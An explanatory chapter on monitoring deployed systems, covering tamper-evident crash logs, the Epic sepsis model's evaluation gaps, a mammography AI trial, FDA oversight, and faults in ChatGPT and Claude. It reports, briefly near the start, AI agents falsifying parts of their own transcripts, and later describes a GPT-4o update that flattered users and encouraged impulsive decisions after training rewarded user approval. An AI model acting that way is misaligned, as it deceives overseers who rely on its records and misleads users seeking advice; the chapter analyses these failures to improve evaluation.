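Engineers can make tampering detectable with a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data that changes if anyone alters the data. For record n in a log, the computer calculates

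hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and hₙ₋₁ is the code of the previous record. Anyone who changes or removes an old record also changes every later code. If the company regularly deposits the latest code with an outsider, it cannot quietly recalculate the whole chain. A deposited code for the Key Largo snapshot would have proved that Tesla had received the file, although it could not have restored a deleted one. Hashes also don't help if the original record is false, as with the AI agents at OpenAI that falsified parts of their own transcripts.

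Crash data has to be kept for as long as investigations and lawsuits take. The plaintiffs in the Key Largo case recovered the snapshot five and a half years after the crash, from a computer that had deleted it within minutes. Koopman, the vehicle safety expert, says in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that Teslas also have a memory card behind the dashboard with data that can go back to the day of purchase. He advises people to let nobody touch the computer after a serious crash and to document who handles it.

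Finally, someone other than the manufacturer must be able to obtain and read the records. Koopman describes the card's format as proprietary and very hard to extract, so a plaintiff can own the car and still need a specialist to read its data. NTSB investigators are in a better position because companies take part in the agency's investigations, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives a company less reason to withhold information. Because of the same law, victims cannot simply use the agency's report as evidence and may have to fight for the underlying data themselves.

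### Recording and reporting rules

UN vehicle regulations, which the EU and Japan apply but the United States does not, require some of this. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant driver supervision. The car must record when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry includes the time and identifies the software, and the manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation. The recorder must hold at least 2,500 entries, or about six months of use.

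Investigators can use this record to determine whether the driver or the system was in control. It would not have exposed Uber's faults, because it contains no labels or predicted paths, and its clock may be off by a second. Regulation 160 requires a separate crash recorder, which stores data such as speed and braking for the five seconds before a crash. The UN forum that writes these rules planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which would also require manufacturers to monitor their cars in use. The EU's AI Act separately requires logging for other kinds of AI.

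California's law on autonomous vehicles goes further in some respects. Cars must store at least the last 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision in a read-only format, and the data must remain available for three years. That would have covered everything that mattered in the Tempe crash. But the law does not apply to driver-assistance systems such as the one in McGee's car.

NHTSA's Standing General Order, a federal order issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes but does not prescribe what a car must record. It covers crashes in which a driverless system or a driver-assistance system like Autopilot was active at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. Under a June 2025 amendment, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, including any that kill someone or injure a pedestrian. They report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly.

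NHTSA publishes data from these reports, but companies can ask it to keep the software version and crash description confidential. The agency also depends on companies to describe crashes fully, which Cruise failed to do in 2023. Tesla would have to report a crash like McGee's today, but the order would not entitle the victims to the snapshot.

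## A hospital sepsis alarm that did worse in use than in testing

After a car crash, investigators know what time and place to look for in the log, but hospital staff may never notice that warning software has missed a patient, because no alert appears. Researchers find such failures by comparing thousands of predictions with what happened to the patients. They have done this repeatedly with the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, a major supplier of electronic medical records.

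In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection damages the patient's organs. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. Epic's model calculates a risk score from each patient's record about every 15 minutes. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, staff get an alert.

### The 2021 test in Michigan

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model when researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

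Their main measure was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The researchers measured 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

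With the threshold set at 6, the model flagged 6,971 patients, 18% of the total, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. The share of correct alerts follows from these counts:

cases caught = 2,552 − 1,709 = 843

share of flagged patients with sepsis = 843 / 6,971 ≈ 12%

Even counting each patient once, only about one alert in eight was right. Clinicians had recognised most of the 843 sepsis cases the model flagged themselves. Only 183 of these patients had not received antibiotics in time, so the model flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up.

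In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before launch. It also pointed out that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more cases than the two-thirds it already missed. Raising the threshold also could not have improved the AUROC, which covers all thresholds.

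### Why the developer's figures were higher

No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, so developers have to choose a definition. Epic counted hospital stays billed as sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic had miscalculated and attributed the gap in results to the different definitions.

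The definition of sepsis alone can change a model's measured performance. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a newer version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and compared the same predictions with three established definitions. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94.

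Another cause is that the model's inputs include doctors' orders. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis in a feverish, confused patient and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Once the orders are in the medical record, the model's score rises. A test on old records counts this as a successful prediction, but on the ward the doctor already suspects sepsis when she gets the alert.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients that measured how the accuracy of the Epic sepsis model depended on when its predictions were made. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time with predictions from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62% with only data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, with only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. *External validation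 of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the model in two county emergency departments. It caught about 15% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* covers more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. The variables associated with sepsis can differ between departments even within one hospital. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant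 association with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 38% in intensive care.

These differences are distribution shifts, and some of them change how an input relates to the outcome. That did not happen with the taxiing aircraft, where the images changed but the centreline kept its meaning. A blood culture order is weak evidence of sepsis in a hospital whose doctors order one for almost every fever, but strong evidence in a hospital that reserves cultures for serious cases. A model trained in one hospital will therefore misestimate patients' risk of sepsis in the other.

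A difference in how common sepsis is can change the share of correct alerts even if the model works equally well. If the model catches a share s of the cases and wrongly flags a share f of the other patients, and a share p of all patients have sepsis, then

share of correct alerts = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

In the 2021 test, s was 0.33, f was 0.17 and p was 0.066, which gives the 12% calculated above. At a hospital where 3% of patients have sepsis, the same s and f would give less than 6%, so about one alert in 18 would be correct.

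### Epic's second version

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan paper appeared, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version, released in 2022, uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version at four health systems that had retrained it and were using it for alerts. The old version kept running in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested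 the new version at three hospitals near Boston without retraining it.

The table counts each hospital stay once. The 2021 test used a different definition of sepsis from the others, and the hospitals used different thresholds.

| Hospitals | Version | Stays with sepsis | AUROC | Cases caught | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 test | old | 7% | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Michigan | new | 4.1% | 0.82 | 60% | 13% |
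| Oregon | new | 6.4% | 0.85 | 60% | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | new | 3.5% | 0.90 | 60% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | new | 1.8% | 0.92 | 60% | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham | new | 2.9% | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts | new, not retrained | 3.3% | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version catches many more cases, but most alerts are still false. MetroHealth has the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts are correct than Oregon's because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory needed 37, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's setting.

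The table also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. When they are included, the new version caught at most about 42% of cases there.

Tuttle and colleagues consider the usual evaluation method too generous because it takes a patient's highest score in the hours before sepsis and ignores earlier false alarms for that patient. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every correct one. Wong and colleagues recommend temporarily silencing repeated alerts to reduce the burden on staff. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, silencing them for eight hours lowered the AUROC further, to 0.53, probably because an early false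 alarm can suppress a later correct one.

By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### How hospitals monitor a model

The quickest way to monitor a model in use is to track its inputs, which may change if a laboratory switches units or a new record form leaves a field blank.

Hospitals can also track how often the model sends alerts. Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients a day and the model normally flags 18% of them. Some variation is just chance, and a control chart, a method from factory quality control, separates it from real changes:

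expected number of flagged patients = 100 × 0.18 = 18

standard deviation = √(100 × 0.18 × 0.82) ≈ 3.8

limits = 18 ± 3 × 3.8, or about 7 to 29

The hospital investigates if the model flags 30 or more patients in a day, or 6 or fewer. With these limits, chance alone triggers an investigation about once a year. But if the true rate rose by a third, to 24%, the chart would take about ten days on average to show it. Limits of two standard deviations would show the rise sooner but would cause a false alarm about every three weeks. Engineers can also add up small deviations over many days to detect a lasting change sooner.

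A change in the alert rate does not show what caused it. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said they were getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new disease may have caused a distribution shift that made the model less accurate. But many patients were critically ill, and even correct alerts can overwhelm a short-staffed hospital.

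To check whether the alerts are right, the hospital has to compare them with outcomes, which may not be known until later. If a model predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, the hospital has to wait a month to judge today's predictions. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* proposes also checking how well such a model predicts five-day survival, which would give an earlier warning of problems.

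Someone must also have the authority to act on the results. Marcus Schabacker heads ECRI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical technology. He wants hospitals to settle, before they introduce a tool, who can override it, who can suspend it and who decides that it is safe to switch back on (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). Research offers hospitals few well-tested systems for monitoring and auditing these tools. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of such systems and found many prototypes but far fewer tests under realistic conditions.

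### When staff act on the alerts

Outcomes are a fair test of a prediction only if the prediction does not change them. A sepsis alert can change them, because it should lead to treatment, which may prevent the sepsis.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless someone intervenes. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of the 100. If nobody acts, 40% of the alerts prove correct and the model catches 80% of the cases. Now suppose staff treat everyone who is flagged, and the treatment works for half of the 80:

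observed cases = 40 flagged + 20 not flagged = 60

share of correct alerts = 40 / 200 = 20%

share of cases caught = 40 / 60 ≈ 67%

The model is as good as before, but both figures have fallen. If the treatment worked every time, no flagged patient would deteriorate and every alert would look false. A hospital that trusted these figures might switch off a system that was saving lives. The hospital also could not easily tell this apparent decline from a real one.

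Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, confirmed the effect in simulations. The better a model was at preventing bad outcomes, the worse it looked. The figure for patients without an alert stays reliable if the model influences staff only through its alerts. In the example, 20 of the 800 unflagged patients deteriorate whether or not staff treat the flagged patients.

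Sepsis data can also be biased in the opposite direction. The consensus definition counts a patient as having a suspected infection only after a clinician has ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt these orders and so help create the diagnosis that makes it look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version launched, which suggests that the effect was small, but all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old version.

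According to *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, the main guideline for publishing prediction models does not require researchers to report how a model's predictions and the treatments that follow might affect its later performance.

### Silent running and random assignment

A hospital can avoid the problem by running a model silently, calculating scores that staff do not see. Dutta and colleagues did this, as did Tuttle and colleagues. Silent running shows how well a model predicts under local conditions, but not whether alerts help patients, because nobody receives any. It is also harder once a hospital depends on a model. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals needed the alerts.

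After launch, a hospital could withhold the scores of a few randomly chosen patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. Ansari and colleagues warn that this becomes ethically difficult once the alerts are part of normal care. They instead propose a statistical correction that estimates how many bad outcomes the treatment prevented and adds them back. In the example above, adding the 40 prevented cases restores the share of correct alerts to 80 / 200 = 40%. The correction worked in simulations, but it needs a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, and hospitals can never be sure they have accounted for everything that influences both treatment and outcome. It also handles only one prediction per patient, while a sepsis model makes dozens.

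Randomised trials avoid the problem by measuring whether patients do better with the software, not whether each prediction came true. In a randomised rollout, for example, a hospital introduces alerts on its wards in random order and compares wards that have them with wards still waiting. This also reduces the ethical difficulty, because every ward eventually gets the alerts.

A trial can show a benefit even from a model with mediocre accuracy. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues at MetroHealth randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients to usual care or to care in which both the clinical team and a pharmacist received alerts from the old version of Epic's model. In 2022 they reported that patients in the alert group received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial was small and tested the alerts together with a pharmacist's help, so it does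 not prove that alerts alone would help elsewhere.

### A randomised trial of mammography software

A much larger trial in Sweden provides firmer evidence for another kind of medical AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's breast X-rays, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, software highlighted suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

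The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years. These cancers show what screening missed. The imaginary bank had no such evidence about the applicants it refused.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
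| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to count a rate up to 20% higher as no worse than standard screening, so the software passed. An earlier analysis found that the software reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

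Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Some of the 76 additional cancers might otherwise have appeared only after more than two years, and others might never have caused harm, so the higher share of cancers found at screening needs careful interpretation.

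The trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of X-ray machine, and its radiologists were fairly experienced. Accuracy elsewhere may differ a lot. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined earlier studies and found an average AUROC of about 0.89 for software working alone, but the AUROC in a new setting could plausibly be between 0.73 and 0.96.

A trial also takes longer than the life of a software version. The last women joined in December 2022, and the full results appeared in January 2026. The trial used version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on past examinations and found that the new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. This apparent improvement also changes which examinations get a second radiologist,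 so the trial's results do not automatically apply to the new version. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants screening programmes that adopt AI to monitor it continuously.

### Should doctors use only models they can read?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposes a different safeguard in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She objects to the common practice of using an opaque model and adding a second, simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model always agreed with the opaque one, nobody would need the opaque one. If it agrees in 90% of cases, its explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are.

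Rudin also denies that opaque models are generally more accurate. When data consist of meaningful quantities such as age and blood pressure, many models often fit about equally well, and some are likely to be simple. For example, a short list of rules using age, sex and earlier offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use. Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would require developers to publish how accurate a readable alternative is.

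The argument is harder to apply to images. Rudin's group has built networks that justify a classification by pointing to similar parts of known examples, but a person still has to judge what makes the parts similar. The philosopher Alex John London, writing in 2019 about calls for explainable AI in general, argued that medicine has long used drugs such as aspirin without knowing how they worked, and that careful testing of results matters more than an explanation. The mammography trial is the kind of evidence London has in mind. Another doubt comes from experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in which people who could see the workings of a simple model that estimated apartment prices were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

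The old version of Epic's model failed even though its form was readable. It used a type of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much like the bank's scorecard. The new version, which combines many decision trees, is harder to read but clearly more accurate. Still, a readable form could have helped people who were allowed to inspect the old model. If they saw that antibiotic orders raised the score, they could have guessed that the model was relying on the doctors' own judgement. Epic maintained that its customers had full access to the model's workings, while the Michigan researchers criticised its secrecy as a proprietary product.

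Rich Caruana and colleagues had described a similar discovery in 2015. A readable model of pneumonia risk had learned that asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying, because doctors had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where treatment protected them. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients. For data of this kind, Rudin's milder proposal would require little of developers. It would not replace outcome trials, because a model's weights do not show whether its alerts help anyone.

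### The US regulator and recalls

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including many AI programs, but not every hospital tool. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and Epic released its first sepsis model without FDA clearance.

For devices that do need authorisation, manufacturers used to have to apply again for significant changes or leave known weaknesses in place. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes with its original application. The plan should describe the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and what effects they may have (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can make those changes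 without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

A maker of mammography software might plan to retrain it every year and release a new version only if it finds at least as many cancers in a fixed set of test images. The FDA would review the method once instead of every version. This makes regressions less likely, but only those the tests can detect. If Epic had tested updates against its original definition of sepsis, each new version could have passed while its alerts still followed the doctors' suspicions.

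The FDA's work on performance in real use is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices based on generative AI, including how to monitor them after launch. It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In November, Schabacker announced that ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a method for evaluating AI devices in hospitals. Health Data Management reports that Schabacker gave no timetable and named no participating hospitals. ECRI has also begun to collect reports of AI problems through its existing medical device network.

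Trials like the Swedish one remain rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had evidence on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Branden Lee and colleagues studied 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, about 6%, in 182 recalls. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The true share of faulty devices is probably higher, because manufacturers can recall a device only after someone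 notices the fault, and a missed tumour or late diagnosis is seldom easy to trace to the software.

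## Language-model faults that evaluation missed

A hospital can compare a sepsis alert with what later happened to the patient, but most chatbot conversations leave no outcome to check. Developers therefore depend on tests before release and users' complaints afterwards. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and that summer server faults at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks. Tests missed both problems. Both companies published detailed accounts, and Anthropic could trace its software faults much further than OpenAI could trace an effect of training.

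### How OpenAI checked an update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Each update involved new post-training, which shapes the behavior of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. The model first learned from good answers written by people or other models. It then wrote its own answers, which OpenAI scored using several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. Training made high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers often tested many small changes separately and then combined them into one model.

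The combined model had to pass several checks before release:

- Offline evaluations measured its mathematics, coding, conversation and personality on fixed sets of questions.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to it, which OpenAI informally called "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations looked mainly for harm that a malicious user could do with it, and also covered its answers about suicide and health. A bad result could block the release.
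- In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new model, and OpenAI looked at their ratings and how they used it.

OpenAI also measured how often its models deceived users or made things up, but mostly to track progress over time, not to block a release.

### Flattery that users liked

OpenAI's April update did well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules for its models discourage it.

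OpenAI gave more weight to good figures than to the impressions of a few testers, and released the update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Besides flattering users, the new version confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which could harm those relying on it for personal advice.

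By Sunday, OpenAI had clearly identified the problem from feedback and internal measurements. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday, it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because people tend to like being flattered. The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, so the test partly measured what the training rewarded. Similarly, Epic's sepsis model looked better than it was because Epic both trained and tested it on sepsis cases identified from hospital billing.

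### Small changes that add up

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first explanation for the model's flattery, which was that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Three days later, in a longer account that it called an early assessment, OpenAI described a combination of causes. The update contained changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards flattery. Memory made flattery worse in some conversations, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

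A made-up example shows how changes that pass evaluation individually can fail when combined. A user asks whether she should put her savings into a doubtful business, and training compares an honest answer with a flattering one. The main training signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Engineers want to add two signals, one based on user ratings and the other on how well an answer fits the user's earlier conversations. Each scores the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

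If the engineers add only one new signal and give it 30% of the weight, the scores are

honest = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

flattering = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

The honest answer still wins, so each change passes its own test. If they add both, the main signal keeps only 40% of the weight:

honest = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.62

flattering = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.78

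Now training favours flattery. Waymo's school-bus fault arose in the same way, from two parts that had caused no such trouble separately.

To find the cause of such a shift with certainty, engineers would have to train a version for every combination of changes, which is 8 versions for three changes and 1,024 for ten. Even then, they might not be able to attribute the shift to a single change. In the example, removing either new signal would solve the problem.

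### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. They affected the software that sends requests to servers and turns a model's calculations into text, but did not change the models.

| Fault | Start | Effect | Requests affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of those to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | from 4 September |
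| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Some to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no share published | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25–26 August | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out | Some to Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share published | 4–12 September |

The first fault grew on 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The problem was much rarer for customers who used Claude through Amazon, where it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, or Google, where it stayed below 0.0004%. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got several poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

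The compiler fault was the hardest to find. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (usually a word or part of a word) and draws one at random from the likely ones. The models calculated these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, had switched some of the operations to 32 bits. Two steps could then produce different results for which token was most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes left out of the draw.

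Anthropic had noticed missing words in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a fast method for finding the most probable words. With certain settings, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic fixed this by switching to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

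### Why the benchmarks looked normal

Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try it, and releases it to a small "canary" group. These checks missed the faults because, according to Anthropic, its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers well from a single mistake.

Rare faults hardly affect an average score. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of benchmark questions correctly, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If this happens to 0.8% of requests, the score falls by

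0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points

On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone moves the score by about

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

which is eight times as much. Engineers would need about 250,000 questions before the drop was even twice as large as the random variation. In the worst hour, with 16% of requests affected, 625 questions would have been enough. But the test would have worked only if its questions had passed through the same routing as users' messages. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

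Complaints were also hard to trace to a single cause, because the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change in traffic.

### Conversations that engineers could not read

Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the bad answers they needed to identify or reproduce a fault.

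In the Key Largo case, victims needed records that a manufacturer held. Anthropic, by contrast, had restricted its own access to users' conversations, to protect people who may have told a chatbot about an illness or a failing marriage. It got around this partly by relying on users who sent in specific examples. This works for garbled text, which people notice and dislike, but users have little reason to report a flattering answer.

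In June 2026 Anthropic began storing all traffic for its most capable models, including that of business customers, for 30 days (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). It promised to log every time a person looked at the data and, in almost all cases, to delete the data after the 30 days. The records should help it detect new attacks, including some spread over many requests. But Anthropic ruled out any use unrelated to safety, so engineers could not use the records to investigate an ordinary drop in quality. Thirty days is also short for an audit trail, given that the plaintiffs in Key Largo recovered their evidence after five and a half years.

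Business customers wanted more privacy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system, introduced in stages from autumn 2026, that stores the records on infrastructure the customer controls. By default, only the customer's staff review them. This keeps an audit trail without giving Anthropic the conversations, but investigators who need to read them will depend on the customer's cooperation.

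### Goblins and other traceable habits

Anthropic identified the change that caused each of its three faults, when that change was introduced and how the fault was fixed. For the compiler fault, its engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the error. The only real gap was Sonnet 4, where they could not reproduce the compiler fault and reversed the change as a precaution.

OpenAI's engineers could list every change in the April update, but they could identify only a likely combination of causes for the fault because training had blended all the changes into the same parameters.

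Developers can sometimes trace an effect of training more precisely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. Its use rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that most of the mentions were in answers to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This setting accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word appeared about 78 times as often per answer with the setting as without it.

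OpenAI then compared answers from training that mentioned these creatures with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. One likely reason is that OpenAI used some of the model's own answers as examples in later training, which made the habit stronger.

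This investigation succeeded because OpenAI had the answers from training and could rescore them, and because the word "goblin" is easy to count. Nobody had to read the network's parameters. No such keyword identifies flattery, which can consist of praise, agreement or leaving out a warning. Whether an answer is flattering depends on what the user deserves to hear.

### Going back to the previous version

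A provider can restore an old model before it knows what went wrong with the new one. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o and continued its investigation afterwards. It could act quickly because the model ran on its own servers, whereas Waymo needed twelve days to install its school-bus fix car by car.

A rollback requires an earlier version without the fault. OpenAI had no obvious one for its models' habit of mentioning goblins, which had grown over several generations. The company had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, and it had to add an instruction about goblins to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex. Engineers also have to know which change to undo. Anthropic's faults overlapped, so reversing one change left the symptoms of the others. Even a successful rollback cannot undo the effects of advice that people have already followed.

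A staged release, which Waymo also uses, limits how many people receive a faulty version. For a language model, the first stage may be a canary group or an A/B test. After the flattery problem, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model and comment on it. Written comments can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in ratings. A larger A/B test would not have helped much if OpenAI still asked mainly whether users liked the answers.

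### Handing risky requests to a weaker model

Rollbacks and staged releases deal with faults in a new version, but a provider may also worry that people will use a model's abilities to do harm. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it considered the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology dangerous enough to need a separate fallback. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers for these restricted subjects. If they detect one, a less capable model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told.

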